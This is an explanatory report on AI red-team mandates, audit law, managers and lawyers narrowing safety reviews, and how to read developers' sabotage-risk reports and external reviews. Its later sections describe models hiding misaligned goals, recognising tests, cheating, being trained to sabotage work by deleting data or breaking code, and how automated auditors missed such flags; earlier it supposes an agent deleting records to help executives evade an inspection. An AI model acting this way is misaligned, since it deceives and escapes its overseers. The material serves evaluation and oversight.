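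Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits begin in 2028 at the earliest and apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls "a self-described policy commitment".

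The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives auditors unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Auditors must also assess the company's internal controls and whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and describe and justify any redactions.

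But the auditors check whether a developer complies with the act and follows its own framework, and the act covers only catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, through autonomous crimes and cyberattacks, or by evading control. A developer could pass the audit without testing its model for political bias.

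It could probably also pass without testing whether an agent would delete records for the chief executive. The act addresses models that escape their developer's control, and this agent would be doing what the developer's own chief executive asked. The act also requires companies to manage catastrophic risks from models that evade oversight during internal use, but deleting a few records before an inspection would rarely be catastrophic.

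One clause prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it called its red team's testing comprehensive while hiding an exclusion for cyberattacks. Courts have not yet decided how broadly the rule applies.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Both promises are voluntary. Their value will depend partly on whether the evaluators can read the red team's mandate, including its exclusions, and whether the company can dismiss them after an unwelcome finding.

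### A sample mandate

Drafters can start from an existing example. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as the policy of a hypothetical AI developer, and an earlier METR version (2025) is free for anyone to copy. Both cover a company's whole approach to catastrophic risk, whereas the following example covers only the red team.

Tarnside is a fictional British developer that sells a chatbot with an image generator and an agent for office work. It has six testers and ten risk categories. The two sensitive categories are political bias and agents that help Tarnside's leaders evade oversight. The company's first mandate reads as follows.

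> 1. The red team helps product teams release safe and reliable models.
> 2. It tests for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, leaks of personal data, child safety, self-harm, hijacked agents and gaps in activity logs. The Head of Product may approve other topics.
> 3. Testers use the public product with its normal safeguards.
> 4. Testing takes place in the two weeks before launch.
> 5. Testers describe each failure and rate its severity. The product team makes release decisions.
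> 6. The Head of Product agrees the final text of the report and briefs the executives.
> 7. The Head of Product may end any test that could disrupt a launch.

No clause in the mandate forbids anything, and an executive could sign it without noticing that it omits two categories. If failures are especially likely in both, as the earlier calculation assumed, omitting them raises the residual risk after a clean report from 16.6% to 41.1%. The other clauses weaken the remaining tests. At 35 hours a week, six testers have 420 hours in two weeks, or about 52 for each of the eight categories. They only have access to the model with its filters on, and the person with the most to lose from a delay can edit their report.

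The redrafted version is longer but still fits on a page.

> 1. The red team may examine any Tarnside model, product, plan or safety claim, including internal tools. Its risk list contains the eight categories above, political bias, and agents that help Tarnside's leaders evade oversight. Any tester may add a category, but only the board's risk committee may remove one.
> 2. Testers must not try to generate sexual images of children, because making one is a crime. The General Counsel owns this restriction, which expires on 31 March 2027 or when Tarnside can obtain legal authorisation. The team instead tests the filter with the image generator disconnected, so nobody tests the generator directly.
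> 3. An external evaluator chosen by the risk committee tests whether agents help leaders evade oversight. The red team tests the other nine categories.
> 4. Testers may challenge the safety argument and recommend delaying or cancelling a release. The Chief Executive must answer in writing before release.
> 5. Testers start with a customer's access. After ten working days they also receive the unfiltered model, its logs and a copy they may retrain.
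> 6. The team has ten weeks, including two with the final version. It spends at least 100 hours on each of its nine categories and 420 hours on targets that testers choose without approval.
> 7. The team sends its report to the Chief Executive, the Head of Product and the risk committee at the same time. The Head of Product may attach comments but not change the text. The committee approves the team's budget and any dismissal of its leader.
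> 8. Anyone may pause a test that endangers outsiders. A pause ends after five working days unless the risk committee extends it. Only the committee may cancel a test.
> 9. Every report includes this mandate, the versions and access tested, the hours per category, unfinished tests and all changes to the plan.
> 10. This mandate expires after 12 months.

The new version still contains an exclusion, but it is narrow, and any reader can check the reason for it. Tarnside's own testers again cover political bias, and an outsider runs the test that involves the company's leaders.

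The most reasonable objection is the amount of staff time required. Ten weeks of work by six people comes to 2,100 hours, five times the original budget. After the minimum hours and the testers' own share, 780 remain for the team leader to allocate. If Tarnside can't spare the hours, it can keep the other clauses and shorten the testing. With the original 420 hours and a fifth set aside for the testers, each of the nine internal categories would get about 37 hours. The tests would find less, but the board would know how little time each category got and could delay the launch or limit who gets the product.

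If the committee's members are close friends of the chief executive, they could still approve bad exclusions as easily as the Head of Product could. Tarnside could reduce this danger by requiring the vote of at least one director whom the chief executive did not nominate, and by showing the external evaluator the whole list of exclusions, including those the evaluator does not help test.

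## How managers and lawyers narrow a review while it is under way

Tarnside's new mandate puts almost every risk in scope, but managers could still narrow the review without changing the mandate's wording. The team leader could give testers a fixed list of prompts for political bias. A lawyer could ask them to drop two questions, and the chief executive could bring the launch forward by a month. These decisions might all look like ordinary management, and the final report would still include the original mandate.

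Most of the evidence about this kind of narrowing comes from interviews, whistleblowers and news reports. It is weaker than the evidence about Lehman Brothers, where a court-appointed examiner read the company's own files.

### Lists that replace testers' judgement

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. One belonged to a four-person group at a social media company, where an AI system wrote comments under users' posts. Managers gave the group a list of keywords to check and assigned each member a different part. When the group met, it discussed only the assigned words.

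An outside expert who tested a chatbot for a Chinese government project had a list of four to five thousand terms compiled by government agencies and companies that monitor public opinion online. His job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot repeated any of the terms.

A list of banned words is useful when a regulator prohibits particular words, and managers can use it to check that staff have tested them all. But a chatbot could recommend a fatal dose of a common medicine without using any of them. If testing the list takes the whole working day, staff have no time to test medical advice, even if no manager forbids it.

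Some companies have little reason to look further. An engineer at an online retail platform told Ren and colleagues that regulators were unlikely to single out her employer, because violations were common in the industry. The company therefore aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety.

Managers can restrict testers' methods as well as their topics. The expert on the government project recalled a manager telling testers to use their imaginations and skip any successful attack that was already online, because the engineers would have fixed it. This instruction may encourage new ideas, but testers who never repeat an old attack can't find out whether the fix worked.

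If every failure in a report falls under a heading on the assigned list, testers may be reporting only what is on the list, or the list may simply be good. To find out which, someone outside the team could plant a harmful answer that contains none of the listed terms and see whether a tester reports it. Managers can also set aside a few hours for repeating old attacks and ask each tester to write down any worries the list doesn't cover every week.

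### Pressure to let the defenders win

Ren and colleagues interviewed a man whose firm tests other organisations' AI systems. He said that his boss implied at the start of one project that the testers should not be too harsh on the blue team, and hinted on the fifth day that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. He also described a government project in which six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

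His counterpart at another firm had tested weather-prediction software. His team broke into the system, paused the sensors linked to the AI and generated reports of invented weather disasters. Senior people liked the invented disasters at first and thought they might be useful for social media promotion. Their mood changed when it became clear that the weakness lay in the system's architecture and that the defenders could not repair it. According to the tester, furious leaders ordered his team to stop the attacks because they wanted the defenders to win.

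The tester blamed the order to stop on anger and did not mention any danger to the public. The order could have been justified if the sensors supplied real forecasts, because people outside the project might have relied on them.

Late testing makes such reactions more likely. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it began just before release. By then, a weak filter may take an afternoon to fix, but a flaw in the architecture can delay the launch by months.

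Stopping a test after a serious discovery also makes the report look better than it should. Suppose a team would have found five serious flaws in ten weeks, but leaders stop the test in week two, after the team finds the first. The report will list one serious flaw, which a reader may take for a fairly good result. A test that ended soon after a bad finding is a warning sign if there is no written explanation of whom the test endangered. A report should therefore give the date testing stopped next to the date of the last serious finding.

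A hint from a manager or lawyer leaves less of a record than an order, but its effect may show in the drafts of a report. If a flaw's severity rating drops from "critical" to "moderate" without new evidence, someone may have pressured the testers. Testers can protect themselves by saving their first rating with the evidence for it, and someone outside both teams can settle disagreements.

Changing how managers judge defenders may also help. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which red teams graded defenders on their response to attacks, which often led to blame, distrust and low morale. If managers instead rewarded defenders for fast and lasting repairs, the defenders would have less reason to want the red team to fail.

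These interviews show that managers sometimes put such pressure on testers, but not how often. The sample was small, at 17 people, and some were recruited through earlier participants, who probably knew people like themselves. More than half had tested AI for less than a year. Five were university researchers, who don't usually have a product launch to protect. The researchers relied on participants' accounts and did not get the managers' versions of events.

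The examples are also only partly direct evidence about internal red teams. The tester at the social media company was an employee, but both of the people who described pressure to let the blue team win were contractors. Contractors may respond differently from employees because an unwelcome report can lose them a client rather than a promotion or a job. More encouragingly, one of the contractors said that after his team used ChatGPT to produce many convincing versions of false information, it began leading the exercises that the larger blue team had previously led.

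### Legal review at Google and Meta

Lawyers can narrow a review more precisely than managers, because they read the questions and the drafts. In an early public example, Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review for academic papers that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, Google asked researchers not to present its technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems.

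Google was reviewing papers that it would publish under its own name. A company can soften a paper for publication and still give its executives the original findings, so the practice did not necessarily leave Google's leaders less informed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faces the more serious accusation that its lawyers changed what the company itself could learn.

In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees accused the company of suppressing research into harm to children, especially in its virtual reality products. They gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents. They studied users and were not a red team, but several had the similar task of finding out how Meta's products hurt people.

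They traced the problem to 2021, when Frances Haugen, another Meta employee, made internal research public. Ten senators later wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company's "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and human trafficking. In the letter, which Senator Blackburn's office (2025) released, they also quoted a whistleblower who said that internal experts could support only "non-sensitive" topics.

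Jason Sattizahn researched virtual reality during his six years at Meta. In written answers to the Senate, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he said lawyers had told him that whole studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge. He said they made him change other studies to collect less incriminating data, forbade certain analyses, and controlled how he worded his reports and who could read them. After one study found that virtual reality caused some users emotional harm, a lawyer allegedly told him to remove every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. He said that when he objected, she agreed the instruction was "ridiculous" but told him they had to follow it.

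His former colleague Cayce Savage led research on how young people used Meta's headsets. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, she said that a lawyer reviewed everything she wrote for anyone except her manager. She was never allowed to do research with children under 13, although Meta was preparing to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10. She instead read public reviews in Meta's app store and found evidence that children were being harmed.

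Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever rejected the accusations as "a few examples stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta whistleblowers claim company buried information on child safety* (2025). She said that since early 2022 the company had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including youth safety and well-being, in its virtual reality division, and that these had led to significant product updates, including new tools for parental supervision. The table compares the allegations with Meta's more detailed replies to The Washington Post, as quoted by Savage.

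| Subject | Allegation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of studies | Lawyers approved, rejected and redesigned them | Lawyers give advice, and research leaders choose the studies and their scope |
| Results | Lawyers edited reports to remove or obscure findings | Lawyers never edit results |
| Rules introduced after 2021 | Meta wanted to reduce its own risk if research leaked | Meta wanted accurate research that would inform product decisions |
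| Children under 13 | Lawyers never let Savage conduct research with them | Meta had no blanket ban, and consulted children and parents when it designed accounts for this age group |
| Study of users' real ages | Meta approved it but never carried it out | Meta was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates |
| Deleted interview material | Meta erased evidence of sexual harm to a child | Privacy law requires companies to delete information that they collect from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent |

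The two sides agree that Meta changed its research rules after 2021 and that lawyers advised on sensitive studies. The Post quoted an internal document with instructions for staff to balance openness against "the risks that naturally stem from conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics". The two sides still dispute whether the lawyers gave orders or only advice, whether they changed results, and why they did so. One person's misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the allegations, because all six whistleblowers gave sworn statements and they had worked on a range of products. But all six had decided to accuse the company, so they may not represent its other researchers.

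The deleted material came from an interview in Germany. According to the whistleblowers, a mother had consented to the interview and encouraged her older son to talk about his younger brother's experiences in virtual reality. Meta did not directly confirm or dispute these events, but said that any such deletion would have been meant to comply with US and European privacy law. Sattizahn and Savage pointed to the mother's consent and replied that those laws applied only if researchers questioned a child under 13 directly or collected information that could identify the child.

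Their account of European law is partly right. The law covers information about an identifiable person even when a relative supplies it, so whether it applied here depends largely on whether anyone could identify the boy from the notes. But Meta could have deleted the identifying details and kept an anonymous sentence saying that a parent had reported sexual harm to a child under 13. A lawyer worried only about privacy should not object to that.

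The whistleblowers complained that lawyers manipulated the studies that went ahead. Sattizahn said they had never alleged a blanket ban on research and had carried out many of the nearly 180 studies themselves. Savage added that approving a study was not the same as conducting it.

Meta's figure of 180 approved studies works out at about four a month, which is good evidence against a complete ban. It is much weaker evidence about which subjects the company avoided, because it leaves out the proposals Meta refused, and there could have been five of those or 500.

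When lawyers narrow a study, its successive drafts show it. A question disappears after a lawyer has read the draft, or a number becomes "some users", and the only explanation is that the original was "sensitive". Researchers should keep every version. A lawyer who wants a change should name the law or lawsuit that worries them, and the head of research should decide whether to accept the advice, then sign the decision. Before anyone deletes data for privacy reasons, a researcher should write a summary of it that identifies no one.

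### A log of refused proposals

The ten senators asked Meta for every proposal about minors that staff had submitted under the protocol. Where the company had rejected a proposal or required changes, they asked who had made the decision and why. An organisation can keep the same information in a log that goes to a board committee every month. For Tarnside, four entries might read as follows.

| Week | Proposed test | Outcome | Who decided and why |
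|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Let the agent send e-mails to real companies | Changed to a simulated mailbox | Team leader: real recipients could suffer harm |
| 3 | Compare answers about two parties' election policies | Refused | Head of Product: "reputational risk" |
| 5 | Retrain a copy of the model to remove its safeguards | Postponed until after launch | Head of Infrastructure: no spare computers |
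| 6 | Check whether the chatbot presses lonely users to buy upgrades | Withdrawn before review | Tester: expected a refusal |

The team leader's decision in week 2 is sensible, since the team can still examine the risk. In week 3 the Head of Product refused a test without the authority to do so, and the committee can reverse that decision. The shortage of computers may be real, but a test run after the launch is no more useful than a refused one to anyone deciding whether to launch. Without the log, the committee probably wouldn't hear about any of these decisions.

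The log should include every change, delay and withdrawal, because a manager who knows that the committee counts only refusals can postpone a test indefinitely instead of refusing it. A proposal can enter the log once a tester has described it in a sentence or two to someone who could approve it, or has decided not to raise it. Passing ideas can be left out.

### Deadlines and unanswered warnings

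Managers can also narrow a review by running it too fast or without proper precautions. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes e-mails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response.

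OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers found, but recognised "a need to move faster". He added that it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

Reporters from The New York Times saw some of the messages, so the account rests on more than the anonymous employees' memories. The newspaper discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its report does not show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, and more monitoring would have helped only if someone had acted on the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own technical report, in which the company acknowledged that it had missed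 or failed to act on several warning signs. These included an alert from a security monitoring tool on 27 June, before the July breach.

A similar complaint about deadlines appeared in 2024, when the Sun Journal carried a report that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure for GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The report cited three anonymous sources. Before testing began, the company had invited employees to a party to celebrate the product.

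Warning more senior people may not be enough. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that since before ChatGPT came out, staff had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board about a different problem, the protection of company secrets. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in its security programme and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

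If a tester warns that nobody is watching an agent at night and managers reply only that the launch is on Friday, they have probably not dealt with the risk. The organisation can require a named executive to decide in writing, within a few days, whether to fix the problem, stop the test, or continue and explain why the danger is acceptable. Some warnings will be wrong, and an executive may have good reasons to continue. Those reasons will be easier to judge if the executive writes them down before anyone knows the test's outcome.

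### Tests that nobody proposes any more

After a few refusals, testers often stop suggesting the same kind of test, even if they aren't afraid to. Suppose it takes ten hours to prepare and defend a proposal. If managers approve nine out of ten, each approved test takes about 11 hours of proposal work on average. If they approve one in ten, it takes 100 hours, and a sensible tester will work on something else.

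When testers stop proposing tests they expect managers to refuse, a restrictive organisation can look as if it has become more open. Suppose testers propose 20 sensitive tests in one year and managers refuse 15. The next year, the testers propose only five, all of a kind that managers approved before, and managers refuse none. The refusal rate has fallen from 75% to zero, but the team still runs only five sensitive tests a year.

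Fear can narrow a review further. Sattizahn said that Meta's lawyers told researchers they could avoid "negative outcomes" only by following legal advice, which he took as a threat. A dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI shows how staff can become cautious even when the company and its critics disagree about the facts.

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. The company suspected them of leaking information about its models' design to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that the three believed the company had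 punished them for being outspoken.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press or going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and left everyone "guessing where the line is". OpenAI replied that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told the Journal that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

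The three researchers are not neutral about the mood at OpenAI, and their letter does not include a survey of their former colleagues. But even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely right, employees who don't know which act broke the rules may avoid several that are allowed, such as asking an outside expert to check a worrying result. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff which rule the researchers broke, without repeating the secrets involved. The researchers also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

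A log of refusals reveals self-censorship only if testers also enter the proposals they gave up on. The clearest sign is a topic that testers often proposed, had refused several times and then stopped proposing, although the product still carries the risk. Someone outside the management line, such as an external evaluator, can ask each tester privately once a year what they would test if nobody could refuse. If four of Tarnside's six testers name the same subject and it appears nowhere in the plan, the board should find out why. The evaluator should report the subjects but not the answers, because colleagues on such a small team could easily guess who said what.

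### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a client, including a company, keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. If a tester tells the company's lawyer that a chatbot might have contributed to a customer's death, the customer's family normally cannot obtain that message in a lawsuit.

Legal privilege can make a review more honest. Testers who expect a hostile lawyer to read their e-mails may write "possible area for improvement" when they mean that someone could die. With privilege, they can be blunt, and an anxious company may agree to examine a subject it would otherwise avoid. Savage quotes Meta's position that there is nothing controversial about lawyers advising researchers on privilege, which is correct as a general statement.

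Privilege can also keep a finding from the engineers who could repair the flaw, if a lawyer must approve every reader. The senators' letter released by Senator Blackburn's office includes an allegation that Meta used privilege to conceal research.

Companies sometimes expect more protection than the law gives them. In a 1981 case about the drug company Upjohn, the US Supreme Court explained that privilege covers what someone tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so sending a lawyer a copy of a test result does not make the result secret. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank had claimed a related protection for documents that companies prepare because of a lawsuit, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. A company could lose protection for a routine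 red-team report for the same reason.

On balance, privilege is useful for legal questions but a poor way to organise testing. Testers can write a report of what they did, what the model answered and how often it failed, and send it to the usual readers. If the results raise a legal question, such as whether the company must warn its customers, a lawyer can answer it in a separate, privileged memo. The board can read both documents, because sharing legal advice with the people who run a company does not normally end the privilege.

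Readers should be suspicious when a document is marked privileged but contains no legal question, or when a lawyer is copied on every technical message. Staff who mark a document privileged should have to name the lawyer and the question they want answered. The board should also know how many test reports are marked privileged and who has been unable to read them as a result.

Lawyers may object to the log of refused proposals because, in a lawsuit, it could give an injured customer a list of dangers that the company had decided not to investigate. Having no log also carries legal risk. Courts in some kinds of case treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge, and employees whose proposals the company refused can testify about them, as Meta's researchers did.

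## Judging a finished review from its report

A board can demand the log of refused proposals and the early drafts of a report. Regulators, customers and journalists usually have only the finished text. They can still learn a good deal from it by making six checks, in this order:

1. Find the stated scope, including the versions tested and the date when the evidence ends.
2. Compare the scope with a list of possible failures that the organisation did not write.
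3. Look for findings that cost the organisation something.
4. See whether the reviewers could disagree in print.
5. Check who made the redactions and who saw the text underneath.
6. Compare the report with later incidents.

Scope is the first thing to check because a frank reviewer and light redactions can't make up for a topic nobody tested. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by its own models is good to practise on because the company published two critiques alongside it.

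### What the sabotage report covered

Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions on its own and so contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It judged this "sabotage risk" to be very low but not negligible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the assessment as practice for a document that the company's policy would require for more capable models.

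The report's scope is easy to find. Anthropic excluded harm in which people's intentions play a central role, as well as lesser misbehaviour such as sycophancy. Most of the evidence dates from before 20 August 2025, about two months before publication. The conclusion also applies to the similar Opus 4.1, but not to the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

The report mainly addresses one of the four risks in the EU's code of practice, loss of control. It does not cover whether Opus 4 could help someone make a biological weapon. The agent that deletes records for a fictional chief executive is also out of scope, because a person gives the order.

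The report covers nine routes to catastrophe, including hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models and distorting decisions in governments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) finds that, on the two routes that concern safety research, Anthropic concentrated on whether a model could spoil experiments and paid too little attention to whether it could steer researchers towards the wrong ones.

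### Findings that cost something

The main conclusion had no downside for Anthropic. Opus 4 had not reached the threshold that would have required such a report, so no decision under the policy depended on the result. Customers were also already using the model.

Anthropic admitted that it lacked high confidence that its sabotage tests had drawn out the model's full ability, and that it expected models in the near future might be able to subvert many of its tests. The most damaging admission was that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful intentions in its written reasoning, which Anthropic's staff and software read to catch misbehaviour.

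The external review contributed a lot to that admission. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It also moved away from this kind of training in newer models. A finding that leads a company to correct its own statement and change how it works is much better evidence of a real review than a list of small bugs.

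### What the reviewers saw and where they disagreed

| | Alignment Stress-Testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship to Anthropic | Employees | Independent non-profit |
| Text | Unredacted report | Unredacted report and planned public version |
| Other evidence | The same information as the report's authors | Draft internal review, sample test data, written answers, one employee interview |
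| View of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed |
| Objections | Some of the framing | Three significant issues and nine minor ones |

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of the report team said that the internal reviewers had checked the report's facts and done their own analysis of many of the results. Both the reviewers and the report team could disagree in print. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the report team did not endorse every concern in the two reviews, and that Anthropic had published without waiting for everyone to agree.

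METR thought Opus 4 might be able to hide a misaligned goal without writing about it, especially after training that discouraged it from doing so. The model might also recognise a test and behave well without any visible reasoning, which would make Anthropic's tests of its behaviour less reliable than the company claimed. METR's third significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because the model was not very capable.

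An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of them before publication, which improved the report but left readers with less evidence of its original faults. Readers should therefore look for a count of objections before and after revision.

Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing. But METR had limited access. It interviewed only one employee and could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into training the new model. METR acknowledged publicly that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion is good evidence that the conclusion followed from the material Anthropic supplied, but weaker evidence that the material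 was complete.

METR was also criticising an argument that Anthropic had written. An evaluator can instead build its own assessment, as METR did in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where it chose the argument as well as judging it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from misaligned agents inside those companies.

### Who made the redactions

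Anthropic decided what to remove from the 2025 report. It cut details of how it filters training data, trains its models and conducts internal research, along with some differences between model generations. It said the cuts were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets, and it marked each one in the text. Both groups of reviewers saw the removed text and could comment on the cuts.

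METR judged the redactions on four criteria:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and what kind of information it was;
- whether the public reasons for removing it were sound;
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

The last criterion is the most useful to outsiders because they can learn whether the argument depends on text they can't see. METR found that only the details about differences between models mattered to its assessment. At METR's request, Anthropic added a description of what it had shared about those differences.

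METR used the same criteria for Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts all five but corrects some of their labels. Anthropic had marked one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive. METR also thought the company could have released part of another passage with little downside.

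Redactions show only what someone removed from a draft. Anthropic also gave METR private information that never appeared in the company's February 2026 Risk Report, and METR did not assess whether it should have. A later section of the report, on automated research, had no redactions for METR to judge but relied heavily on evidence the public could not see.

### METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

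METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews. It recommends the first review, which shows the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review in response to Anthropic's revisions. Publishing both reviews solves the 2025 problem of objections disappearing.

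METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. The model might recognise artificial scenarios, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In its own trials, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

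Anthropic's 2025 report listed nine routes to catastrophe. The 2026 report listed eight, leaving out leaks that sabotage the developer. In 2025, Anthropic had described this as the route it was least able to rule out, but also the furthest from direct catastrophe. That distance may be a good reason to drop it, but someone who read only the 2026 report wouldn't know that it had been dropped.

In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review of the section on automated research. Anthropic's main evidence was the survey of 16 staff described earlier. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even 16 such answers could not establish that the risk was very low.

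Five of the 16 people initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them for clarification and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, though one of them had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but METR had seen only summaries of the conversations.

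METR accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use. If it had relied on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed. An executive could truthfully tell a board that METR agreed with the conclusion without mentioning that METR thought the company's evidence was inadequate.

Anthropic also had the right to veto these 2026 reviews but didn't use it, although METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about the model's training. METR could say publicly that it was doing the reviews, so people would probably have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive information but not block publication.

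### Later incidents

Smaller incidents can test a report's assumptions long before any catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the estimate to reflect its uncertainty.

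The incidents involved later models, so they don't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4. But they weaken a kind of evidence it used in 2025, when it argued partly from the absence of concerning incidents. METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording such incidents. According to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

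Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not consider the platforms where contractors rate and test its models as a source of risk. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on those platforms. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it changed the report's risk estimate from "very low" to "low".

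The February text gave no sign that the filters were missing. A reader with a list of everyone who could use the models, including contractors, might at least have asked about the filters.

### Planting failures to test the testers

A reader of a clean report also needs to know the testers' detection rate, which an organisation can measure by planting known failures without telling the testers where they are.

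In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used this method on the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Starting from an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models mostly behaved normally on other work, and the researchers did not train them to conceal the sabotage. Two benign models served as a comparison.

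An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations and wrote a report on each of five models. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence about the saboteurs and a probability of sabotage below 50% for the benign models.

On its own, the automated auditor found only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but those flags got lost in the summaries and average scores because many other conversations showed unrelated erratic behaviour. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A report that gives only averages could hide the same problem, so readers should check whether a person read the worst examples.

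Three saboteurs are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. An auditor who catches half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. Bowman also knew he was looking for planted saboteurs, whereas in an ordinary audit he might expect to find none. On the other hand, the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

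The main limitation is that the sabotage was overt. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model making only small errors that resemble honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, and that a model that recognises an audit might avoid being caught. METR raised a similar objection to earlier trials of this kind in the 2025 report. Finding broad, common and easily triggered misbehaviour is little evidence that auditors would find something rare or sophisticated.

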